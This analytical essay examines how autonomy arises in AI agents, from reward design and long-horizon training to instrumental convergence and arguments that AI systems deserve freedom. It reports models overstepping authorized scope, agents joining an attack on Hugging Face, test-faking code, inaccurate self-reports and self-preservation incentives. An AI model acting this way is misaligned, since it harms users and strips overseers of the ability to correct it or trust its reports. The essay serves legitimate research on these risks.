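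Planning could also arise in a model trained only to predict text. A model can continue the record of a chess game more accurately if it can work out good moves, and the record of a negotiation if it can work out what each side wants. Carlsmith thinks planning is more likely to appear by accident the more useful it is, so his argument from by-products isn't independent of his argument from usefulness. He adds that several systems could interact to produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. He offers these as possibilities, though, and in 2021 he couldn't tell from GPT-3's output whether it planned.

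### Whether long tasks require persistence

A forum essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, makes the stronger claim in its title. In the essay's behavioural sense, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long real-world projects are full of surprises, so a system that can complete them must be good at getting back on course. The essay concedes that it is vague and that its point seems almost tautological.

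Training might select for the ability to get past obstacles because small differences in it compound over a long task. If a task contains 30 obstacles and an agent gets past each one 90% of the time, it finishes about 4% of the time. At 99% per obstacle, it finishes 74% of the time. Rewarding finished tasks therefore strongly favours agents that don't give up. An obstacle may be a missing file or a rule that someone put there on purpose. Unless the developer penalizes breaking the rule, the agent earns the same reward for getting past either one.

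*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, says that AI systems "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote code that returned the answers a test expected instead of solving the problem, though neither its users nor Anthropic had asked it to cheat. This is good evidence that training can reward behaviour nobody wants, but weaker evidence that it makes AI systems more driven, since faking a test result is a way to stop working early. The page also says that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them, so it doesn't claim that the autonomy is purely accidental.

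The main objection is that a very capable system can still behave like a tool. A system that is good at working out which action would produce the most of one thing could be just as good at doing so for another, without a lasting attachment to either. Many long tasks also break down into short ones. The essay's example of a long task is a book series with a lot of foreshadowing. An author can decide on the ending, write it down, and check the notes while drafting each chapter, and a language model could do the same with each chapter as a separate job.

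This objection works well for writing and design, where the plan can stay fixed, but less well for a project like getting a building permit, where an office may reject a form and the plan has to change. If a person revises the plan, the AI system can remain a tool, but it isn't running unattended. A system that revises the plan on its own needs some persistence. So persistence probably does come with long tasks that are both unpredictable and unsupervised. But this is persistence in an assigned job, and the system may show no sign of pursuing anything once the job is over.

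### An agent that learns not to ask

Designers can also produce autonomy through the way they score mistakes. Suppose an agent gets its task right 90% of the time. Success earns 1 point, an error costs L points, and asking a person costs 0.2 points but guarantees success. Asking is therefore worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Going ahead without asking is worth

0.9 − 0.1 · L.

The penalty L that the designer chooses can determine whether an agent learns to ask or to proceed, even if its ability stays the same. If L is 4, going ahead is worth 0.5, which is less than asking, so the agent learns to ask. If L is 0, going ahead is worth 0.9, which is more than asking, so the agent learns to proceed. Going ahead and asking are worth the same when L is 1.

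| Training set-up | Value of asking | Value of going ahead | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost 4 points | 0.8 | 0.5 | To ask |
| Errors cost nothing | 0.8 | 0.9 | To proceed |
| Errors cost 4 points, but nobody answers questions | 0.3 | 0.5 | To proceed |

In the last row, the agent loses 0.2 points for asking a question, gets no reply and has to go ahead anyway. So even a designer who worries a lot about errors can train an agent not to ask questions, if the training environment has no people to answer them.

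Better agents also ask less. For an agent that is right with probability p, asking pays only if

p < 1 − 0.2/(1 + L).

When L is 4, this threshold is 96%. An agent that improves from 90% to 97% will stop asking, even though nobody has changed the reward. That may be what its users want, as long as the 4 points reflect how much an error harms them.

Suppose each error loses users 4 points, but the designer copied the scoring of a benchmark that records only passes and fails, so L was 0 in training. The agent proceeds, and its users get 0.5 points per task instead of the 0.8 they could have had. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help when they should, suggests that training often omits this penalty. It reports that current training rewards completed tasks and answers people prefer, and that neither reward penalizes an agent "for confidently solving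 the wrong problem".

Whether the autonomy counts as intended depends on why the designer set L to 0. If she did it because questions annoy customers, she intended the agent to ask less. If she never thought about questions, the agent's silence is a by-product, even though it follows from a number she chose. The agent and the reward look the same in both cases, so it would be more informative to show each designer what the agent does and see whether she changes the penalty. If she leaves it unchanged, she has decided to accept the agent's behavior, whatever she had in mind at first.

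### What the experiments show

Researchers have seen models learn to ask fewer questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a language model had to work out which object a user meant, and some requests needed two or three questions. Before training, it asked questions in 51.9% of the conversations that needed none, and asked none in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. A model trained to imitate correct examples asked the right number of questions in 89.1% of the conversations that needed two. One trained with a form of reinforcement learning did so in 64.7%, mostly because it gave its answer one question too soon.

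With another form of reinforcement learning, the model in one training run stopped asking second questions altogether after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end of training, it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three. It averaged 0.881 points, while the model that answered too early averaged 0.918, so abandoning the second question probably wasn't the highest-scoring behaviour. Training can apparently make a model ask too few questions even when the reward favours asking more.

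The users in the training environment also affect how many questions a model asks, at least when they are simulated. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training one model with patient users and another with impatient ones. Both learned to ask much better questions, but when they could decide when to stop, they asked too few compared with a version whose number of questions was fixed to match the number of missing details. With patient users, the patient-trained model got answers to 1.86 fewer questions on average than that version, and the impatient-trained model to 4.78 fewer. A company that trains its agent with busy users could end up with one that asks too few questions even when users have time to answer.

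Training can also move a model the other way, toward asking for help. *HiL-Bench* reports that models rewarded for well-judged questions, with a safeguard against never asking, asked better questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database queries also got better at asking for help in software engineering tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that knowing when to ask is a fairly general skill and that developers can train for it. *SpeakRL* (2025) likewise reports that a model rewarded for when and what it asked had a success rate 80% higher than the original model's.

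But asking more isn't always an improvement. Like asking, saying "I don't know" is an alternative to guessing, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for it directly controls how often models give wrong answers. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), one model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% after training to abstain, largely because it declined questions that other models could answer. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as before, so the training had made it more cautious but not much better at judging when to abstain.

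Developers can't necessarily get the same result by telling a finished model the penalty for asking questions. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses payoffs much like those in the example, but states them to the models instead of training on them. At the highest penalty, a model would get the best expected score by never asking, yet in one comparison the models asked between 20.3% and 96.2% of the time. Several asked more often with a small penalty than with none. Some models therefore ask too much, and the simple calculation is a better guide to what training encourages than to what a given model will do.

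The length of the training examples also affects persistence. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a small model to imitate a stronger one doing command-line tasks. They varied only how much of each example the small model saw, from about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) to about 16,000. They gave each trained agent eight attempts at every test task.

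| Length of each training example | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error | Average steps in a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 61 | – |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 82 | 10.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 83 | 12.7 |

When trained on the shortest examples, the agent tended to stop too soon. With 12,000-token examples, it recovered from more errors and succeeded more often. With 16,000-token examples, it took more steps to achieve about the same number of successes, which Dang and colleagues interpret as a sign of too much persistence. The difference is only about two steps, and the study covers imitation, not reinforcement learning. It also didn't measure whether the agent asked questions. Still, the study is direct evidence that longer training examples can make an agent keep going longer.

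*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) finds that the longest successful attempts at hard tasks made worse training material than the shortest successful attempts at the same tasks. Which model produced the examples seemed to matter more than how many mistakes and recoveries they contained.

Ordinary agent training can also have effects outside the task. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained a model on harmless examples of using software tools. Afterward, it leaked information without being asked in 15.5% of tests, up from 4.6%. But it never schemed in separate tests for scheming, so the researchers describe the effect as narrow.

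Finished products vary so much that training for long tasks can't be the only influence. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) reports on 300 unscripted sessions with leading models. Some models asked the user too much, in 52% of sessions, while others never asked. The surrounding software also makes a difference. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often coding agents given harmless requests did things outside their authorized scope, such as deleting unrelated files. The rate was 5.4–27.7% in three permissive products and 0.2–4.5% in one that asks before continuing. These results make it hard to blame the model's training alone, since the developer also chooses whether the product asks.

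### Three cases from 2026

OpenAI trained an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and in the spring the model disproved a geometry conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, reports that the model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one case, staff had told it to share a result only inside the company, but the instructions for its project asked for public submissions, and it followed those instead.

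OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this model to remember them helped it stay within bounds. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the following weeks. These are OpenAI's judgments about its own model, but it had little to gain by inventing the failures.

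In the most serious case, which came to light the same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

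OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and at most a few percent of them joined the attack. That low share isn't very reassuring, because most of the others never made contact with the group. Of the 533 agents that were in contact some hours before the attack and still active during it, over 90% took part.

METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI calls one of the models involved "highly persistent", which is consistent with persistence being part of the cause but doesn't prove it. Shortly before the investigation began, METR had called for inquiries into, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, according to The Decoder.

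In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says the model had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it could carry on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model was also less reliable at reporting what it had done.

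Giving up a planned release is strong evidence of what OpenAI wants, though autonomy wasn't the only factor in the decision. The inaccurate reporting also counted against the model, and a company under investigation for one incident has strong reasons to avoid another. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model built for difficult work with limited human involvement. OpenAI wanted the model to push through difficulties by itself, and considered it a fault when doing so took the model beyond what its users had authorized.

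### Whether one kind of independence brings the other

The three cases support a distinction between independence within an authorized scope, which OpenAI deliberately sought, and independence beyond it, which OpenAI tried to remove. A sceptic could reply that this distinction understates developers' responsibility. If training an agent to overcome obstacles predictably makes it overcome restrictions too, then a developer who chooses that training has in effect chosen both results.

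Longer jobs lead to more violations partly because they give an agent more chances to overstep. Suppose an agent oversteps once in 20,000 actions. The chance that it oversteps at least once is about 0.5% in a job of 100 actions and about 39% in a job of 10,000, though the agent is no more inclined to overstep in the longer job. A developer doesn't need a theory of persistence to predict that longer jobs will bring more violations unless the rate per action falls.

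OpenAI's July report suggests that the inclination changed too, since earlier models gave up at restrictions that this one tried to get around. Jain has said that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra also fell short about two months after OpenAI published its lessons from the earlier model. All of this supports the sceptic's view.

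However, this is difficult, not impossible. OpenAI says that training its long-running model to remember instructions helped keep it within bounds, but the company didn't report whether the model remained as persistent. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code never overstepped in a set of tasks that spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped 17.1% of the time when they removed that statement. Some of these cases may reflect genuine uncertainty about the limits, which clearer instructions or a well-timed question could resolve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case, because they recognized the limit and ignored it.

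I expect persistence to bring some overstepping by default, with the amount depending on what else the developer trains for and how closely people watch the model. OpenAI would presumably switch to an equally persistent model that stayed within its scope if someone offered it one. It gave up a release when it didn't have such a model, which is good evidence that it didn't want the overstepping.

The overstepping may still have been foreseeable, and each new case makes it less plausible to say it wasn't. OpenAI has said it will look into what made GPT-6.1 Astra worse at staying within its scope. If OpenAI finds that the training that fixed the "laziness" also made the model less likely to respect limits, a developer who repeats that training without a remedy will know what to expect. Carlsmith would still tentatively call the result unintended, but the developer would have accepted it in advance.

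## Whether an AI system could extend its own autonomy or set its own goals

When OpenAI's agents exceeded their authorized scope, they were apparently still working on tasks people had given them. A system could go further by learning to seek more independence because it helps with whatever the system is trying to do, or by coming to choose its own final goals. Seeking independence requires only ordinary reasoning about how to achieve a goal, but philosophers disagree about whether a rational machine could choose its final goals.

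### Advice that turns the adviser into an agent

In the forum essay *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers a company that asks a tool AI for the best way to reach some goal with the company's resources. The AI is itself one of those resources, so if it is smarter than the company's staff, the best plan for almost any goal may be to make it an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

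A commenter objected that a system able to plan this "already is an agent by definition". The reply was that it might only be listing plans by quality, with "use this software as an agent" at the top. A planner that only ranks plans is still a tool AI. The commenter is right that the planner already does much of what an agent does, but the company would still be giving it a new power to act.

The same discussion explains how such a planner could mislead people without intending to. Suppose it ranks plans by how likely they are to succeed if people start to carry them out. Plan A is an open proposal to make the system an agent and give it resources. Plan B would have the same effect but is titled "How to give everyone a hug and a pony". If people who read plan A usually stop it, but nobody objects to plan B until it is too late, plan B ranks higher.

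This can happen only if the planner considers plans that change the planner itself and its developers score plans by results alone. A commenter offered Google Maps, which considers only routes, as a counterexample. Someone answered that Google had narrowed the search in advance, and that narrowing it safely for a general planner is the hard part. That seems fair, but the danger then depends on how the planner is designed. Developers could, for example, mark down any plan that gives the planner new permissions, though they would have to recognize such plans even when the permissions were only a side effect. Armstrong's plan also needs people to carry it out, so it would extend the system's autonomy only if its owners took the advice.

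### Independence as a means

An AI agent that can already act doesn't have to persuade anyone to give it more autonomy. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any system that pursues a goal efficiently has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't make further progress once disabled. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) emphasizes that nobody needs to program this motive in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated Omohundro's idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means raise the chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations. The usual examples are self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged.

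Control over one's own actions fits easily on this list. If a dispatcher can halt an agent that is booking freight, the freight is slightly less likely to arrive. This gives the agent a reason to avoid the dispatcher, even if it doesn't value freedom or fear shutdown.

However, that reason may not determine what the agent does. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that a means can serve one of an agent's final goals without serving them all taken together. Suppose the freight agent's final goals are to book the freight and to stop when the dispatcher tells it to. Ignoring the dispatcher helps with the first goal but violates the second, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much weight each goal has. Omohundro's argument therefore shows that independence is often useful to an agent, but not that the agent will seek it even when that conflicts with its other goals. Developers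 would still need to give obedience enough weight, and OpenAI's trouble with persistent models suggests that they can't yet do this reliably.

### When an agent should leave its off switch alone

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a different way to weaken the motive. Developers could have a machine pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, instead of giving it a fixed objective. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) explain that such a machine always has some incentive to seek guidance, and even to let people switch it off, before it acts. Russell supports this with a game called The Off Switch.

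A simple version with invented numbers shows where the incentive comes from. An agent is considering a purchase for its user and wants whatever is good for her. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would want the purchase, which would then be worth 10 to her. Otherwise the purchase would cost her 10. If the agent goes ahead without her, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the agent waits and she switches it off whenever the purchase is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent does better by letting her keep the switch, since she would use it only to prevent a mistake.

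But she may make mistakes too. Let p be the agent's probability that the purchase is good, and e the chance that she makes the wrong decision, whichever decision is right. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e) and going ahead is worth 10(2p − 1), so waiting is better when

p < 1 − e.

The agent should defer to its human overseer as long as its confidence in its own answer is lower than her reliability. If she is right 90% of the time, it should stop deferring once it is more than 90% sure. Its incentive to defer therefore shrinks as it learns her preferences, much as better agents have less reason to ask questions. The incentive also disappears if the agent is confident and wrong, which is when people most need to be able to switch it off.

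Wright and Sparks agree that uncertainty about people's ends is essential, but they call its role in Russell's account ad hoc and say it isn't clear what kind of uncertainty the machine needs. The argument also assumes that the agent already cares about what its user wants. An agent with some other final goal would have no reason in this calculation to keep the user in control.

### Why a rational agent would keep its final goal

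According to the standard argument, an agent that did have some other final goal would not give it up voluntarily. Suppose an agent's final goal is to produce as much of U as possible, and it could rewrite itself to pursue V instead. It expects these results:

| The agent's choice | Units of U | Units of V |
|---|---|---|
| Keep goal U | 100 | 5 |
| Switch to goal V | 10 | 1,000 |

The agent has to judge the switch by its current goal, U. Keeping that goal gives 100 units of U and switching gives 10, so it refuses. The thousand units of V count for nothing, even if the agent understands that it would value them highly after the switch.

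Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers an AI that maximizes paperclips and wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. He describes an exceptional case in which it would switch. A more powerful AI captures it, reads its source code and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captive agrees because this produces more paperclips. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give a milder example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it. In both cases the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the old one, not because it has reconsidered what is worth doing.

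The argument assumes a fixed goal in at least two ways. First, it assumes that the agent has a single final goal, defined well enough to score every option. Second, it assumes that the agent can change this goal only by making a decision, which it evaluates by that same goal. People's goals can change without such a decision, as when someone slowly loses interest in stamp collecting without ever deciding that this would be good for her collection.

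The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if the machine changed its goal for that reason, its real goal had never been paperclips, but something like "paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He later conceded that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The answer also protects the theory from counterexamples, since anyone can say that an agent that changes its final goal had a different one all along.

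*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires the agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that switches from goal U to goal V no longer has U after the switch, so giving up U isn't a failure to take the means to a goal it still has. This argument works well when the agent doesn't choose the switch. It is less convincing when the agent chooses to switch while it still has goal U, because it then knowingly picks the option that is worse by its own standard. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that changing goals needn't be irrational, which is no reason to expect that an agent will change them.

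### Totschnig's case for full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues that a machine's goals need not be fixed and that it could set its own, an ability that philosophers since Kant have called autonomy. He calls this "full autonomy", a phrase that Mitchell and colleagues use differently. He claims only that nobody can rule out such a machine, not that anyone could build one today.

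Totschnig begins with two objections to the standard argument, both of which he considers inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest goals, as when a political activist decides to live for her family, so machines might too. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left people with a jumble of motives and no truly final goal, and Totschnig grants that this is sometimes true. The second is that it seems odd to call an agent fully rational if it could never reconsider its goal. Defenders respond by warning against assuming that every intelligence resembles ours. Häggström goes further, suggesting that human flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what we want, and offers a drug addict who robs his old mother as the nearest human equivalent to the single-minded machine.

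Totschnig considers one objection decisive, which is that an agent's goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world. The agent has to interpret the goal. The philosopher Steve Petersen asked whether a paperclip-shaped object is still a paperclip if the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, into more of these objects. A machine that decided it wasn't would stop well before converting the universe. Precise technical definitions only postpone the problem, because they depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, an instruction about "phlogiston", which chemists once thought burning materials released, would be puzzling to carry out now. Totschnig concludes that a learning machine that reinterprets its goal is, for all practical purposes, fully autonomous.

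That conclusion seems too quick. Suppose a city in 1850 orders a contractor to rid a district of "miasma", the bad air that people blamed for cholera. The contractor learns about germs and cleans the water supply instead. The city didn't expect this, but she is still trying to carry out its order and hasn't set herself a new goal. Totschnig is right that people may lose control this way, and it may matter little to those who live with the result whether the machine changed its goal or only its interpretation. But only changing the goal is autonomy in the philosophical sense.

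His other argument concerns whether the machine would accept its goal as valid, and it comes closer to self-set goals:

1. An AI at least as capable as a human would understand the world in general, including its own construction and history.
2. It would therefore understand what goals are, and know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle.
3. It would see that a goal without such a basis is irrelevant.
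4. So it would not pursue just any goal people gave it, but would adopt one that seemed valid in light of the values it recognized.

Many of his opponents accept the first premise. They could dispute the second by saying that a machine's goal is whatever it acts to bring about and needs no authority. The largest gap is between the third and the fourth, because a machine could understand that a goal has no justification and still be motivated to pursue it. Similarly, a person can know what a chess club's rules require of its members without wanting to join.

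Häggström, replying to a similar argument by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, imagines a superintelligent Go player that learns that killing people violates the Ten Commandments. It has no reason to care, since its goal is to win at Go. He says the player would change its mind on moral grounds only if three disputed claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them.

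Totschnig's argument doesn't depend on the first of those claims, because he expects a general AI to change its goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. But his argument does require that the values an AI recognizes move it to act, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. It is also hard to see why an agent whose values come from its own will couldn't endorse the goal it already has.

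Totschnig argued in 2020 that machines seemed to have fixed goals only because each understood a narrow domain, as a self-driving car understands traffic. Language models have since become less narrow and can discuss ethics, the nature of goals and their own construction at length, but they still mostly do what users ask. This is some evidence that the ability to discuss values doesn't by itself produce new goals, though Totschnig could reply that the models' understanding is still too shallow.

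Human experience gives Totschnig some support. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), observes that people often change their goals dramatically as they grow wiser, and that there is no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. He suggests that an AI might come to see the goal of protecting human values as a banal product of its origins, as we see our drive to reproduce. But people are the only example, and Pär Segerdahl, writing on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2022), suspects that Totschnig is still projecting a human self-image, though a more flattering one, onto machines.

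Both sides could also be partly wrong. Häggström, crediting Armstrong, suggests treating an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asking where such paths can end. If almost any goal is stable, designers can choose freely. If every path leads to the one true morality, their choice hardly matters. An intermediate possibility is that only a limited number of goals might be stable, and designers would have to pick a starting goal that leads to an acceptable one. They would then have less control than the standard argument implies, but more than Totschnig thinks likely.

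### Responding to reasons without choosing one's own law

Wright and Sparks want machines that can judge whether an end is good, not only how to achieve it. They think a machine that skilfully serves a pointless end isn't really intelligent, even if people wanted that end. But they don't propose Kantian autonomy, because machines may never be capable of the freedom it requires.

Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, illustrate the idea with Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money and neglects everything else. An assistant built on the usual economic model checks whether he prefers money to friends and rest, and if so helps him get richer. One built on ideas from Aristotle treats his true goal as the kind of wealth that fits into a good life, and helps him pursue that. Sparks and Wright see the appeal of the economic assistant, which leaves Ebenezer in charge, but they reply that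 he can have full authority over his goals without having full authority over what the machine will help him do.

Such a machine would have more control than today's products over which ends it served. It still wouldn't necessarily set its own goals, since its designers would have told it to act on good reasons and presumably have trained its sense of what a good reason is. It also wouldn't necessarily run with less human involvement. A machine that took its doubts about Ebenezer's life seriously might consult him far more often than one that just invested his savings, and the main drawback is that he might not want its opinion.

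### Who would want a machine with its own goals

Most customers have no use for an AI system that sets its own goals. A firm that buys an agent to do its accounts wants the accounts done, and would be annoyed if the agent decided to pursue something else. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the self-driven systems that researchers are trying to build, such as laboratories that run their own experiments, from systems that would govern themselves by rules they made themselves. Nearly all the commercial and military reasons for autonomy are reasons to build self-driven systems.

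Some researchers are interested in AI systems that set their own goals. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls building autonomous artificial entities a fundamental goal of AI research, and describes building human-level entities that set their own goals and values as an unsolved challenge. Scientific curiosity is a good reason to work on this problem, though a paper on how such a machine might be built is not evidence of a plan to sell one.

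Neither OpenAI's charter and research plans nor Anthropic's stated reasons for auto mode include self-set goals as an aim, though a smaller laboratory could have other aims and a company could choose not to disclose such an aim. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that even operating without any oversight or control is generally not a desirable goal for a system, because the people it acts for would lose control of it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) accepts Totschnig's view that a machine could revise its goals, and treats this as a reason for human oversight.

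### Barnett's moral argument

The clearest case for giving AI systems more freedom is moral. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that entitlement to freedom depends on the kind of mind someone has, not on what it is made of. We let children grow up, take on adult freedoms and become powerful. If an AI has the mental capacities that we consider sufficient in people, he sees no good reason to refuse it the same freedom just because it runs on chips.

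Barnett also imagines parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them. The law protects the child from abuse, but if she develops a preference of her own that conflicts with her duties, even a harmless wish to collect paperclips, her owners may rewrite her mind. Most people would be horrified. Barnett thinks much discussion of AI safety proposes the same treatment for advanced AIs under the name of alignment.

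Barnett accepts that humanity might lose much of its relative power as a result. He compares this to the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution although many aristocrats stayed rich. Because AIs are unfamiliar and hard to predict, he would extend their freedoms gradually and restrict those that behave dangerously, as the law restricts violent people.

Barnett (2024) also makes a practical argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, suggesting that AIs with legal ways to pursue their goals would have less reason to deceive people or escape. This assumes that they would gain more by obeying the law than by breaking it, which might stop being true if they became much more powerful than the institutions that enforce it.

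The most familiar objection is that children usually grow up to want things of moral value, while AIs might want something worthless or feel nothing. Barnett thinks that advanced AIs will probably have rich preferences, and that consciousness might arise in them easily, since it seems widespread among animals. He may be right, but the argument depends heavily on these claims, because it gives no reason to free a system that has no experiences and no preferences that matter morally.

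The comparison with children also fails in one practical respect, because nobody can copy a child a million times. A commenter pointed out that if a government paid every AI a basic income, people could bankrupt it by making more AIs, so the state would have to decide which ones could exist. If AIs had to work instead, their wages would probably fall to what it costs to run them. Barnett answered that subsistence wages aren't inherently wrong. Another objection, in the discussion of *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, is that focusing on economic rights shifts attention from the most vulnerable AIs to the most powerful.

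The example of the engineered child doesn't show that anyone should build autonomous AIs. It is wrong to create a person to be a servant, but one can avoid that wrong by not creating her. A developer who took Barnett's argument seriously could decide to build only systems without morally important preferences, if there were a way to tell which systems have them. Legal freedom also isn't the same as setting one's own goals, since an AI could be legally free to pursue a goal its developer chose.

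Other philosophers address the choice of goals more directly. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that human-grade AI should be free to explore values other than those its makers might impose. Their view gives developers a reason to deliberately let such an AI set its own goals.

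### What the learning process can reach

Learning can change anything that feedback affects and that the system is able to alter. Whether a self-teaching system could extend its own autonomy therefore depends on whether its permissions meet both conditions.

Suppose a coding agent improves by rewriting its own software, and its developers keep whichever version finishes the most test tasks. One file lists the commands that need a person's approval. A version that leaves the file alone finishes 40 tasks in a day, and one that happens to delete the list finishes 60. The developers' rule selects the version that no longer asks for approval, even though neither they nor the agent were seeking independence. If the list is on a separate system that the agent can't edit, the same process will improve the agent's coding without removing the need for approval. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its benchmarks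 and selection rule where its agents can't edit them, in much the same way.

Even if an agent can't change its own permissions, people can change them. Anthropic switched Claude Code's default to auto mode partly because users approved nearly every request. There is no evidence that Claude sought this, but an agent can gain autonomy this way just by performing well enough that people stop wanting to check it. An agent that learned from its users' reactions might also discover which kinds of request they approve without reading. It could then learn to influence their approval even if it could never edit the settings.

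An AI system's goals are harder to protect from change than its permissions. AlphaGo Zero's designers could fix what counted as winning because the rules of Go define it. Unlike the agent with goal U, a language model has no line of code that specifies its final goal. Any goals it has depend on the numbers that training adjusts, so training can change them even if the reward formula stays the same. The model hasn't chosen such a change in Totschnig's sense, because its own judgment about what is worth pursuing may have played no part in it.

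A model's judgment could help set its goals if the model also produced its own training. In Absolute Zero, a model writes its own exercises, but the answers are checked by running Python. If a model wrote exercises about which aims are worthwhile and also marked the answers, its present values would shape its later ones. Something similar could happen if Claude, which already leads some of the research behind its successors, wrote the standards for training them and nobody reviewed those standards carefully. Developers might allow either arrangement simply to save labour, and people would then no longer decide what the next model was for. The standard argument suggests that a model in this position would try to pass on its existing goals, while Totschnig would expect it to revise them.

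An agent is autonomous in the stricter sense of *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* when nobody retains authority over its goals, wherever those goals came from. Barnett mentions an AI that serves a billionaire and carries on after his death, doing what it thinks he would have wanted. If nobody inherits the authority to redirect it, that AI is autonomous in this sense, although it chose none of its final goals. A model that proposes its own goals to an owner who can refuse them is not autonomous in this sense, provided that the owner understands the proposals and the model can't change who gets to refuse.
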